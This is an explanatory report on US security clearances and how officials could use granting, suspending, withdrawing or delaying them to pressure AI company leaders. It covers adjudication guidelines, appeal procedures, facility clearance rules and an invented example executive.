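# Government Security Clearances as Political Leverage over AI Company Leaders

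## Security clearances and why some AI company leaders hold them

A security clearance is a government's official finding that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. Governments classify information when they judge that its release would harm national security, and they limit who may see it mainly through clearances. In the United States, most holders are soldiers, civil servants, intelligence officers and employees of defence contractors. Some leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now hold clearances too, largely because the military and the intelligence agencies have become customers of these companies.

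The executive branch can grant and revoke clearances, which gives officials leverage over anyone whose work depends on one. They could use it for purposes that have little to do with secrets, such as punishing an executive who criticises a policy or turns down a contract. An executive who hears one classified briefing a year can easily do without a clearance, but one whose company depends on classified contracts probably cannot.

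### From sponsorship to access

To apply for a clearance, a person needs sponsorship, which is a government body's statement that they need a clearance for a given job. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use, criminal record and past employers, and investigators check the answers. In the next step, called adjudication, an official weighs the results against written guidelines and decides whether the person qualifies. For most contractor staff, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon, both investigates and decides. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA decide on their own people. When the job ends, the sponsorship ends too, and the clearance lapses without any finding against the holder.

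A clearance alone does not give its holder permission to see particular classified information. The holder must also have a work-related need to know it. Someone cleared to the highest level who works on satellite images, for example, may not read reports from human agents unless the work requires it. *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job advertisement from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a post that involves tracking each employee's eligibility, classified access, briefings on joining a programme, debriefings on leaving it, and approvals from the government customer. Officials can refuse at several of these points, and an agency can cut off access without revoking the clearance.

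The ordinary clearance levels are based on how much harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some holders of Top Secret clearances also get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and which they may read only in specially protected rooms. The Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has its own scale, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists as a separate category. The department's high-level clearance, Q, can cover nuclear weapons information and corresponds roughly to Top Secret, with the L clearance below it. A Q clearance could matter to an AI company that wants to know whether its models would help someone build a nuclear bomb, because the officials who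 can recognise a correct answer may discuss it only with people cleared to hear it.

Companies need their own clearance, called a facility clearance, to hold classified contracts. The government grants it only after reviewing who owns, controls and manages the company.

Key management personnel are the officers and directors on whom that finding depends. The most senior manager and the security officers must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. For many of the others, the board can instead pass an exclusion resolution, which formally bars an uncleared officer or director from classified information and from influence over classified work.

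### How AI leaders come to hold clearances

Classified contracts are the most direct route to a clearance. Google and OpenAI both have classified agreements with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that the full texts are not public. OpenAI has built an industrial security team for this kind of work. Its job advertisement describes a high-volume queue of clearance and access cases, and requires the person managing them to already hold Top Secret eligibility and SCI access. This is good evidence that clearances are routine among OpenAI's staff, but only indirect evidence that its executives hold them. However, a facility clearance requires the company's most senior manager to be cleared, so a company that does classified work under one cannot limit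 clearances to its engineers.

Other leaders have reason to seek a clearance so that the government can warn them about spies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggested granting clearances to vetted laboratory personnel so that agencies could share intelligence on threats to AI companies. It also noted that cleared staff cannot pass what they learn to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to fix the problem, and that the company needs a secure room for briefings. As an alternative, it suggested the "tearline", a declassified extract that gives the warning without revealing how the government obtained it.

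The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in May 2026 and that is now before the Senate, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) run a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI developers. The bill defines "cleared industry personnel" as company employees or representatives with a suitable clearance and a demonstrated need to know. Only suppliers of AI services to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department would be eligible, so a company that stopped selling to them would also lose its eligibility for warnings. To prevent one form of abuse, the bill would bar the NSA's director from choosing participants so as to give one company a competitive advantage over another.

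Some people at AI companies held clearances in earlier government jobs. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) links this kind of recruitment to a wider effort to stop hostile governments from spying on the companies. A past career does not reliably show whether someone has a clearance now. Nakasone needed access to classified information to run the NSA, but whether a retired official still holds a clearance depends on whether a government body still sponsors it.

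Military reserve commissions are the newest route to a clearance. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who previously led research at OpenAI. Three more followed in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

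These officers advise generals on technology while keeping their civilian careers. The obvious worry is conflicts of interest. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that, according to the Army's spokesman, the officers must file financial disclosures, stand aside from anything that affects their own finances, and submit each task to legal review. The Army did not mention clearances when it announced the second group. Given the work, some of the seven very likely hold clearances, but their commissions alone do not prove it.

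Nobody outside the government can count how many AI leaders hold clearances, because the government publishes no list of holders by name and companies seldom volunteer the information. Public evidence indicates only that several leading companies do classified work and employ cleared staff, and that a handful of their directors, advisers and executives have held posts in which a clearance is normal.

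### Permission to see secrets and condition of office

In every case so far, the clearance gives a person access to classified information. The Senate committee's bill likewise defines "security clearance" as "an authorization to access classified information". A chief executive who loses this kind of clearance keeps the job but loses access to the briefings, and may have to leave the classified side of the business to others.

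A clearance can also be a condition of holding a job. A CIA analyst who loses one can no longer do the work and will usually lose the post. Presidents and members of Congress, by contrast, see classified information by virtue of their office and need no clearance. There is good reason to keep this exemption, since without it the officials who do the vetting could overrule the voters. If a law required the head of an AI company to hold a clearance, officials would gain a similar power over the choices of shareholders and boards. They could remove a chief executive by withdrawing the clearance, and the possibility of removal could influence how the next one behaves.

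An executive without a personal clearance may lawfully run an AI company, but the company cannot then keep a facility clearance, which requires its most senior executive to be cleared. This is a nuisance for a firm with little classified business, but the board of a firm that depends on such business may have to choose between the contracts and the chief executive. A personal clearance then starts to work like a requirement for the job, even though no law makes it one.

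### What the law requires now

No US law or order now in force appears to require the head or directors of a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) to hold a clearance just to run it. The closest rules are all tied to government contracts or voluntary cooperation.

The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy, is the most likely place to look. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the many AI provisions in the 2026 version. The most relevant is section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires and to put it into the procurement rules. Contractors with the most capable systems will face the strictest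 requirements and will have to protect those systems to a standard similar to that for the government's own national security systems.

Congress included insider threats in the framework, but that passage concerns the department's own workforce. The section does not require company heads or directors to hold clearances. The secretary might still write personnel rules under the heading of physical security, but they would bind only companies that chose to contract with the department.

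The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees on 6 October. The AI headings in a subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee include a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly. At least those two concern AI systems rather than who runs the companies.

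President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading that part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, and it does not require executives or directors to be vetted. It may still increase the demand for clearances, because the NSA will judge models' hacking abilities through a classified benchmarking process, and a company that wants to discuss the classified details of its own model's results will need someone cleared to do so.

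The framework's terms are harder to judge because the administration has kept them private. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the framework secretive. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), citing Axios, reports that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use of them. If that is right, the government has already negotiated over who inside a company may access its models. The unpublished terms could also include conditions on particular people, but the scheme is voluntary, so a company could, at least formally, refuse them by not taking part. The White House accord of September 2026 also consists of voluntary commitments, so it cannot make a clearance a legal condition of running a company.

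### Proposals to vet the people in charge

The case for screening company leaders as well as engineers rests on the risk of theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that an adversary who stole an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would immediately gain the equivalent of decades of work and trillions of dollars. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, reported severe vulnerabilities in the security and management of frontier AI. If the danger is that grave, it seems odd to exempt the person who can order the safeguards switched off.

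Security clearances are poorly suited to keeping an untrustworthy leader away from a commercial model's weights. The weights are ordinarily company property, not classified information, so a chief executive who loses a clearance can still reach them. Withdrawing the clearance protects only the government's secrets. Preventing access to the weights requires either restricting access to the models directly or making vetting a condition of the post.

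No prominent proposal seems to take that last step explicitly. Mitch and colleagues came close in two ways. Under the strictest of their governance models, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect high-risk developers and suspend their operations. Their summary of the model describes oversight through audits, incident reports and government penetration tests, but doesn't mention security clearances for chief executives. They also suggested that the government help companies screen employees, much as it already does for transport workers.

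In a comparison of 126 recommended security measures with existing standards from American agencies and independent bodies, some critical measures had no explicit standard. One was the vetting of investors and "other positions of influence", with foreign ownership and control as the example. Those positions could plausibly include directors and chief executives. A legislator who wanted to vet them would have to borrow a test of fitness from the rules for defence contractors or write a new one.

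## How a clearance is refused, suspended or withdrawn

Officials across the executive branch use one set of guidelines to judge whether contractors' staff, soldiers, spies and civil servants are fit to hold a clearance. Officials who refuse or revoke a clearance under these guidelines must normally give reasons and consider a reply. They can also end someone's access in ways that require neither, and an official with a political motive would have good reason to prefer those methods.

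### From the form to the decision

The questionnaire gives investigators leads and tests the applicant's honesty. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, set the rules for judging applicants in Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Under these guidelines, refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers is normally enough for an applicant to fail. Deliberate omissions also count against applicants, so hiding a small debt can do more damage than admitting to a large one.

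President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires everyone with access to classified information to let investigators obtain their financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent lasts until three years after access ends. Investigators may use it only on certain grounds, such as unexplained wealth. A start-up founder whose shares have multiplied in value could raise that concern, although under the guidelines, showing that the money came from a lawful source resolves it.

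Contractors' staff waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to government figures reported by ClearanceJobs: 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A first Secret clearance took 197 days. Both waits had grown since the first quarter, when the fastest 90 per cent of cases took 227 and 156 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

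The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a much lower average of 57 days for Top Secret cases, but that covers only the investigation. ClearanceJobs points out that the council's reports also mix contractors with civil servants and many military recruits. Older figures are a poor basis for comparison because GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the data for 2020 to 2024 underestimated the time taken.

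An agency that needs to act quickly can grant temporary eligibility while the first investigation is under way. If the final decision goes against the applicant, that access ends immediately.

The government continues to check clearance holders through periodic reinvestigations and continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official and commercial records produce an alert when something new turns up, such as an arrest. Contractors have complained about how these alerts are handled. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is now gathering more information on how officials resolve them, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). Until the agency publishes some of that information, an executive whose alert has been open for months can't easily tell whether that is unusual. The agency is also experimenting with AI in background checks.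 An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human.

### The 13 guidelines

Directive 4 has 13 guidelines, lettered A to M. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each lists conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that reduce it.

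Adjudicators must judge the whole person. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. A single serious problem can still justify refusal, and officials must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", which means refusing the applicant.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, is likely to cause problems for AI executives because it covers substantial business interests abroad or in foreign-owned firms, and AI companies raise money worldwide. Guideline K protects companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so someone who took training code when leaving a rival laboratory could fail under it. Drug use is treated more strictly, because the law bars agencies from clearing a current unlawful user of controlled substances and allows no waiver.

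Guideline K would also cover the Pentagon's accusation against Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary. Officials alleged that he had disclosed sensitive information about Air Force One to the media, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* (2026). Kendall said he would sue to get his clearance back, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

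Instead of refusing a clearance, adjudicators can approve it with a warning or on a condition, such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. If an executive's foreign investments are worrying but manageable, a condition may protect classified information well enough. Officials who revoke the clearance anyway ought to be able to explain why a condition would not have worked.

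### Political views and lawful speech

No guideline lists criticism of a president, a party or a policy as a ground for losing a clearance. The closest is Guideline A, on allegiance, which covers advocacy of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States, and sympathy with people who use violence or other illegal means for purposes such as influencing the government. An executive who calls a weapons programme immoral, or refuses to sell models for it, has done none of these things.

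The guidelines do not expressly protect political views or party membership either. They prohibit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation.

A hostile official could also use broad wording in the guidelines. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers "questionable judgment" and "disruptive" or "inappropriate" behaviour. Guideline L treats even unpaid work for an organisation that publishes on defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology" as a possible conflict of interest. An AI chief executive on the board of a think tank that writes about chip exports would fit that description. A security office can approve such a role, or the executive can give it up. The rule has a sound purpose, because people who discuss defence for a living have more chances to reveal secrets by accident, but officials could also use it against executives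 who take part in public debate.

The Energy Department has a firmer rule against abuse. Its clearance regulations, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (10 CFR Part 710, eCFR, 2016), forbid officials to use the procedures for any "improper purpose", including attempts to "coerce, restrain, threaten, intimidate, or retaliate against" people for exercising rights under a statute, regulation or departmental directive. That list omits constitutional rights, but the ban on improper purposes is probably broad enough to cover retaliation for free speech. Officials who break the rule are subject to disciplinary action, but the rule does not provide for restoring the clearance.

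### Contesting a refusal or revocation

Officials who decide that someone fails the guidelines must ordinarily explain why in a document usually called a statement of reasons. The person's options after that depend on the employer and the agency.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 sets the minimum rights for everyone. President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10865* (1960) gives contractors' staff stronger rights, which Clinton's order left in place. The Pentagon handles contractor cases under its directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), and administrative judges at its Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hear the disputed ones. The Energy Department applies Part 710 to both its own employees and its contractors.

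| | Government employees | Contractors' staff | Energy Department clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Executive Order 12968 | Executive Order 10865 | 10 CFR Part 710 |
| Who decides | Agency adjudicators, then an appeal panel or the agency head | The department head or a delegate; in disputed Pentagon cases, an administrative judge | A local manager or an administrative judge, then an appeal panel |
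| What the person may see | Reasons, supporting records and the investigative file, as far as secrecy and disclosure law allow | The same, plus a summary of certain evidence withheld for security | Reasons, a summary of certain withheld evidence, and an unclassified transcript |
| Questioning of hostile witnesses | No right to it | A right, with exceptions | "If possible", with exceptions |
| Deadlines in the rule | 30 days for the agency to supply documents | None in days, only "reasonable" time | A target for almost every step |

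A government employee may reply in writing, hire a lawyer, and appear in person at some point before someone other than the investigators. Appeals go to a "high level panel" of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head appoints the panel but may decide an appeal personally instead.

Contractors' staff must reply under oath and can then cross-examine people who gave evidence against them. Exceptions apply to confidential informants and to witnesses who cannot appear because of death, illness or another cause the department head accepts. If officials rely on such an exception, the person gets a summary of the evidence, and only the department head may make an adverse final decision, after personally reviewing the case. The written result must include a finding on each allegation. Under the order, an adverse decision is "in no sense" a finding about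 loyalty, so officials who present a contractor's revocation as proof of disloyalty are misusing it.

Under the Energy Department's procedure, the administrative judge can summon witnesses and must make a finding on every piece of damaging information. The judge may not consider how losing the person would affect the department's work, so an AI executive can't argue that an important series of model tests would collapse without them. Three headquarters employees, only one of them from the security field, hear the final appeal on the existing record. Someone who loses must wait a year before asking for reconsideration, and then needs both a job offer that requires the clearance and either new evidence or proof of reform.

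These are real protections, but everyone who decides a case works for the executive branch. Executive Order 12968 and the Security Executive Agent's guidelines also disclaim any right a person could enforce against the government, although courts still hear some constitutional claims.

### Ways round the procedure

Suspension removes a person's access before the case against them is argued. Under the guidelines, adjudicators should consider it when concerning information emerges about a clearance holder, and neither executive order limits how long it may last. The review rights in both orders cover refusals and revocations, so a suspended person may have no decision to appeal. Acting first is often sensible, because someone who may be passing secrets to a foreign service should not keep access to them while awaiting a hearing. Energy Department suspensions at least leave a record, since officials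 must immediately give the person general reasons in writing. The later steps have target dates, but under Part 710 a missed target "shall confer no procedural or substantive rights".

An agency head can also skip some or all of the ordinary procedure. Under Executive Order 12968, the head or principal deputy can remove a particular step by certifying that it would damage national security by revealing classified information. The head can drop the whole procedure by determining that it would be inconsistent with national security. Section 9 of Executive Order 10865 gives department heads a similar power over contractors' staff, which they may not delegate. In each case the determination is "conclusive". One senior official has to take responsibility for it, which creates some record, but neither order requires that official to explain it or allows an appeal.

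Withdrawing sponsorship is simpler still. Access must end when a person no longer needs it, and Executive Order 12968 makes the agency's judgement of that need "a discretionary determination" that "shall be conclusive". If sponsorship is withdrawn during an Energy Department review, the review normally stops without a final decision. Most withdrawals are innocent, and the holder may prefer one to a revocation, which future employers and agencies would ask about. But a withdrawal need not contain any allegation, so a person who suspects a political motive has little to rebut.

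Officials can leave an application unanswered. Neither order sets a deadline for the first decision, and the right to a review begins only after a refusal. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* records that in 2023 Congress repealed a subsection on shortening the clearance process. Agencies still have speed benchmarks for average cases, but these do not entitle any one applicant to an answer. Adjudication alone takes 126 days, so an applicant who has waited 200 cannot tell whether the delay is deliberate or due to a backlog. Delay leaves the weakest record of any route because there is no decision to challenge.

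Presidents can bypass the agencies, although neither order has a clause that lets a president revoke a named person's clearance. They rely instead on the Constitution, which Clinton also cited as authority for issuing Executive Order 12968. A president could amend that order, but not the statute behind it. That statute, formerly *50 USC 435* and now 50 USC 3161, requires standards under which executive branch employees are told why they are losing access and can respond before final action. It also preserves agency heads' other powers to cut off access, which weakens the guarantee.

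A presidential order can leave a better record than a quiet withdrawal of sponsorship. The 2025 orders publicly named their targets and gave reasons, so the people affected had a document they could challenge in court.

Officials can announce a revocation publicly while telling the clearance holder very little. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 clearances in a post on X. In *Purged by Tweet*, Hannah (2026), who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, describes hearing the news from a friend and receiving no warning, interview or specific allegation.

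### What the whistleblower law forbids

Section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids agency officials from taking or threatening action against a person's clearance in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures. The person must reasonably believe the information shows a violation of federal law or rules, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law protects disclosures to supervisors, agency heads, the Director of National Intelligence and inspectors general (agencies' internal watchdogs), as well as some reports to Congress. It also protects lawful testimony and cooperation with an inspector general.

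The whistleblower law covers contractors' employees. That probably includes an AI company's chief executive, but an outside director who is not an employee is harder to fit within the text. The law also defines an "access determination" to include the judgement of whether someone has a need to know. It therefore appears to apply when an agency withdraws a whistleblower's access on the pretext that the work no longer requires it.

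A person has 90 days to appeal within the agency, and an inspector general should normally report on the facts within 180 days. The appeal succeeds if the disclosure contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows that it would probably have made the same decision without it. In judging that, the reviewer must give the "utmost deference" to the agency's own assessment of the security threat. A successful appellant can recover the lost position, back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. An unsuccessful appellant has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The law does not provide for court review. For someone in Hannah's position, the last appeal would go to the office that made the original decision.

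This law has wide gaps. During an investigation, an agency can suspend a clearance for up to a year without facing an appeal under the law, and for longer if its head or a delegate certifies that this is necessary to prevent "imminent harm to the national security". The ban applies to "agency personnel", a phrase that does not obviously include the president. It also protects only whistleblowing, so it does not protect an executive for criticising a policy in a newspaper, funding an opposition candidate or turning down a military contract.

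*Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the website shared by the inspectors general, describes a parallel presidential directive under which complaints of reprisal go to the agency's inspector general. That directive also applies only if the employee made a protected disclosure.

### One executive, two routes

Suppose Helen Pruitt, an invented chief executive, runs a company that tests its AI models for the Energy Department to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Her first clearance, a Top Secret clearance for a Pentagon contract, took the typical 243 days. The Energy Department then gave her a Q clearance based on the same investigation, because agencies must generally accept one another's investigations.

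Two years later an alert reveals that she owns a large share of a foreign firm and never reported it. A local security official interviews her, is not satisfied, and recommends suspension. The manager, who has two working days to decide, agrees. If everyone then takes the full time Part 710 allows, the case runs as follows.

| Step | Days allowed | Days since suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Manager proposes a formal review | 10 | 10 |
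| Head of personnel security approves it | 30 | 40 |
| Pruitt receives the detailed allegations | 30 | 70 |
| Pruitt asks for a hearing | 20 | 90 |
| Hearing begins | 60 | 150 |
| Judge decides, after receiving the transcript | 30 | 180 |
| Decision reaches Pruitt through the manager | 25 | 205 |
| Pruitt appeals | 30 | 235 |
| Appeal panel takes up the case | 15 | 250 |
| Panel decides | 45 | 295 |

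The total leaves out the hearing, the preparation of the transcript and any time that papers spend between offices, and officials can extend several of the steps. Pruitt has no access throughout, but she knows what she has to answer, can bring the firm's records and her own witnesses, and gets written findings. If her failure to report the holding was a mistake and she has since sold it, she has a reasonable chance of winning.

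Now suppose Pruitt's finances are in order, but she has told a newspaper that the government is deploying AI weapons recklessly, and a senior official wants her out. The department tells her company that she no longer needs access for the testing work, and she loses it that day. Because no one has accused her of anything, she gets no statement of reasons and no hearing, and the department's judgement about her need for access is conclusive.

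The whistleblower law does not help her, because a newspaper interview is not a protected disclosure. If she had taken her complaint to the department's inspector general, she could appeal. Her case might then take 330 days to reach the Director of National Intelligence: the full 90 days to file, 180 for the inspector general's findings and 60 for the second appeal. That does not include the time the agency took to decide.

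Pruitt could regain access quickly if she found another agency willing to sponsor an executive whom the Energy Department had just dropped. Executive Order 12968 requires officials to reapprove her without a new investigation if the agency needs her to have access within five years of her original one, she still works for the same company, and nothing relevant has changed.

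## How one leader's clearance becomes pressure on the company

An official who revokes a chief executive's clearance can also endanger the company's contracts, because the company's facility clearance depends on that person. The industrial security rule (32 CFR Part 117) creates this dependence and applies to almost every company with a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency enforces the rule for contractors of the Pentagon and many other departments.

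### Who must hold a clearance

eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires three officials to obtain and keep clearances. The senior management official, usually the chief executive, has final responsibility for protecting classified information. The facility security officer runs the security programme from day to day, and the insider threat official looks for employees who might steal or leak secrets. One employee can hold both security jobs, and a company that loses that employee can fairly easily replace them with someone already cleared. For firms that handle classified nuclear information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* similarly requires clearances for the senior management official and the security officer.

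Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), the Pentagon's instructions to its own officials, also requires a corporation's chair of the board to hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. If directors take turns as chair, everyone who could fill the role needs a clearance, though the company has to wait only for the current chair's. These details may soon change. In March 2026, a Pentagon official told a committee of government and industry representatives that a new version of the manual was about to go out for a month's review, according to Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

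Majority owners and any other officials who can influence the company's management or its classified contracts also count as key management personnel. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the agency may require these people to hold clearances or allow the board to pass an exclusion resolution. The resolution must bar the person from classified information and state that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's classified work.

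An ordinary director fits that description well enough, because the director leaves the room when classified business comes up and the rest of the board can outvote any attempt to interfere. A company can keep foreign citizens on its board this way, as long as the senior management official is a U.S. citizen.

### Why a chief executive is harder to work round

A board would struggle to make the same statement about a chief executive, who sets budgets, promotes the managers in charge of classified work and decides which models the company builds. The senior management official also has duties that require a clearance, such as staying fully informed about classified operations and making decisions based on classified threat reports. Under the rule, that person cannot delegate accountability for the site to a subordinate.

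A company might try to avoid this pressure by naming someone else, such as its head of government sales, as senior management official. But the Department of Defense manual allows the agency to examine the company's governance documents and decide who holds the authority. Even if the agency accepts the substitute, the chief executive still counts as key management, so the agency must either require a clearance or accept an exclusion resolution that is hard to believe. An official could approve this arrangement for a friendly company, reject it for one that criticizes the government, and give plausible reasons both times. Some companies reduce the problem by moving classified work into a separately cleared subsidiary, though an AI subsidiary would probably still depend on its parent for models.

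Founders who control their companies are even harder to exclude, because the board has to pass the resolution excluding them. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes Elon Musk as owning and controlling SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. Few boards would want to certify that someone with that much control has no influence over a major part of the business.

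A director who loses a clearance can also cause trouble for a company when the rules are unclear. Executive orders since January 2025 have removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials, some of whom sit on contractors' boards. Charles Sowell, an industry member of the advisory committee, complained at the March 2026 meeting that companies still had no formal guidance on what to do about these directors. A board can probably exclude such a director and continue operating. A cautious board might instead ask the director to resign, which would give the government more than it had demanded.

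### From a suspended clearance to lost contracts

Under the Department of Defense manual, a company's facility clearance is at risk as soon as officials refuse, suspend, revoke or withdraw the clearance of someone who must have one. To keep its facility clearance, the company must immediately remove that person from their post and exclude them from all classified information. The agency then considers how serious the allegations are, how much authority and influence the person has actually given up, and whether the company has cut off their access. Since a suspension can start this process, a board may have to remove its chief executive before anyone has proved the allegations.

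The federal rule also allows a milder option, temporary exclusion. After a "changed condition", such as a new appointment, the board may pass a resolution excluding the senior management official from classified information while the government decides whether to grant a clearance. Another cleared employee must be able to take over the security duties in the meantime. This resolution omits the statement about influence over classified work, so the chief executive can go on running the company.

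This option clearly suits a new leader waiting for a first clearance, but it may not cover a leader whose clearance has been suspended. A company could argue that a suspension is a changed condition and that the review will end in a decision on eligibility, but the manual's more specific instruction is to remove the person. The agency can also decide how long a temporary exclusion may last. Officials could therefore treat two companies in the same position quite differently.

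If the company does not satisfy the agency, the usual next step is to invalidate its facility clearance. The company then cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the government customer agrees. The agency must give the company written reasons, a list of corrections and a deadline. It must also notify every customer that has a classified contract with the company and everyone who checked the company's clearance in the past year. Each customer has 15 days to decide whether work may continue. Once the company has fixed the problem, the agency restores the clearance and notifies the same people.

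The agency can go further and revoke the facility clearance if the company cannot or will not fix the problem. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, although a customer may decide that letting the company finish a contract better serves the national interest. To regain the clearance, the company needs a new request from a government customer.

Section 117.9 gives the company no hearing at any of these stages. The leader may have one, but it moves much more slowly than the decisions about contracts. Helen Pruitt, the invented chief executive whose Energy Department case could take 295 days, might disprove the allegations and still find that the company had replaced her.

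### Withholding or delaying a clearance

Officials can put pressure on a company without revoking a clearance. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance; a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. If nobody does, the company cannot compete for classified work and has no refusal to contest.

Companies new to defence work, as many AI companies are, often want to start before the full investigation is over. The rule lets the agency give them an interim facility clearance at its "sole discretion". This clearance depends on key managers who usually hold interim clearances themselves. If one of them loses eligibility, the Department of Defense manual requires the agency to withdraw the company's interim clearance. But the manual does not count the withdrawal of a contractor's interim eligibility as a denial, suspension or revocation. The company could therefore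 lose its right to do the work without any official adverse decision against its chief executive.

Officials who deliberately delay a personal clearance can blame large backlogs. At the March 2026 meeting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reported a backlog of 3,000 cases at the level used for Top Secret clearances and 9,000 at the level used for Secret. Industry members said that approval of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. Applicants can now follow their cases through automated emails, so an executive may learn at which stage a case has stopped, but the emails are unlikely to reveal that someone requested the delay.

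A company can also lose its facility clearance through lack of work. If it has done no classified work for 12 months and has no immediate prospect of a contract, the agency ends the clearance after 30 days' notice. A department can therefore cause a company to lose its clearance by quietly no longer inviting it to bid, without accusing anyone. This is slow and works only if other departments don't hire the company, but the paperwork would look routine.

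### Leaving a clearance in place as a favour

Vetting turns up problems that officials can reasonably judge in more than one way. Suppose a chief executive has a large investment abroad and a history of reporting it late. An adjudicator could revoke the clearance, attach a condition or accept the executive's explanation. If a senior official arranges the lenient result, the executive has reason to be grateful, but also to worry, because an agency may reconsider its earlier decision to grant access.

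Companies can receive favours too. A customer can allow work to continue under an invalidated facility clearance. The agency can waive parts of the industrial security rule, and a company that asks for a waiver must propose how long it should last. If the waiver expires mid-contract, the company will want to be on good terms with whoever decides on the next waiver.

Leniency given as a favour is the hardest kind of leverage to detect because nobody involved has a reason to complain. The executive keeps the clearance, the official keeps a cooperative contact, and competitors don't see the file. It may also do the most damage to security, since it works best on people who should have lost their clearances. But a lenient decision alone is weak evidence of a favour, because fair adjudicators often forgive old mistakes.

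### Personal information and criminal exposure

An executive who applies for a clearance gives the government an unusually full account of their private life. The industrial security rule also requires the company to give investigators relevant personnel and supervisory files on request, along with security and human-resources records, and to arrange private interviews with employees during working hours. Investigators looking into a chief executive could therefore read staff complaints that the board has never seen.

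Continuous vetting keeps adding to a clearance holder's file. The government is extending Rap Back, an FBI monitoring service based on stored fingerprints, to contractors' staff in stages, starting with people whose prints have been on file since May 2018. It has also begun using a new vetting questionnaire for five-year updates, with 2,500 users in the first group.

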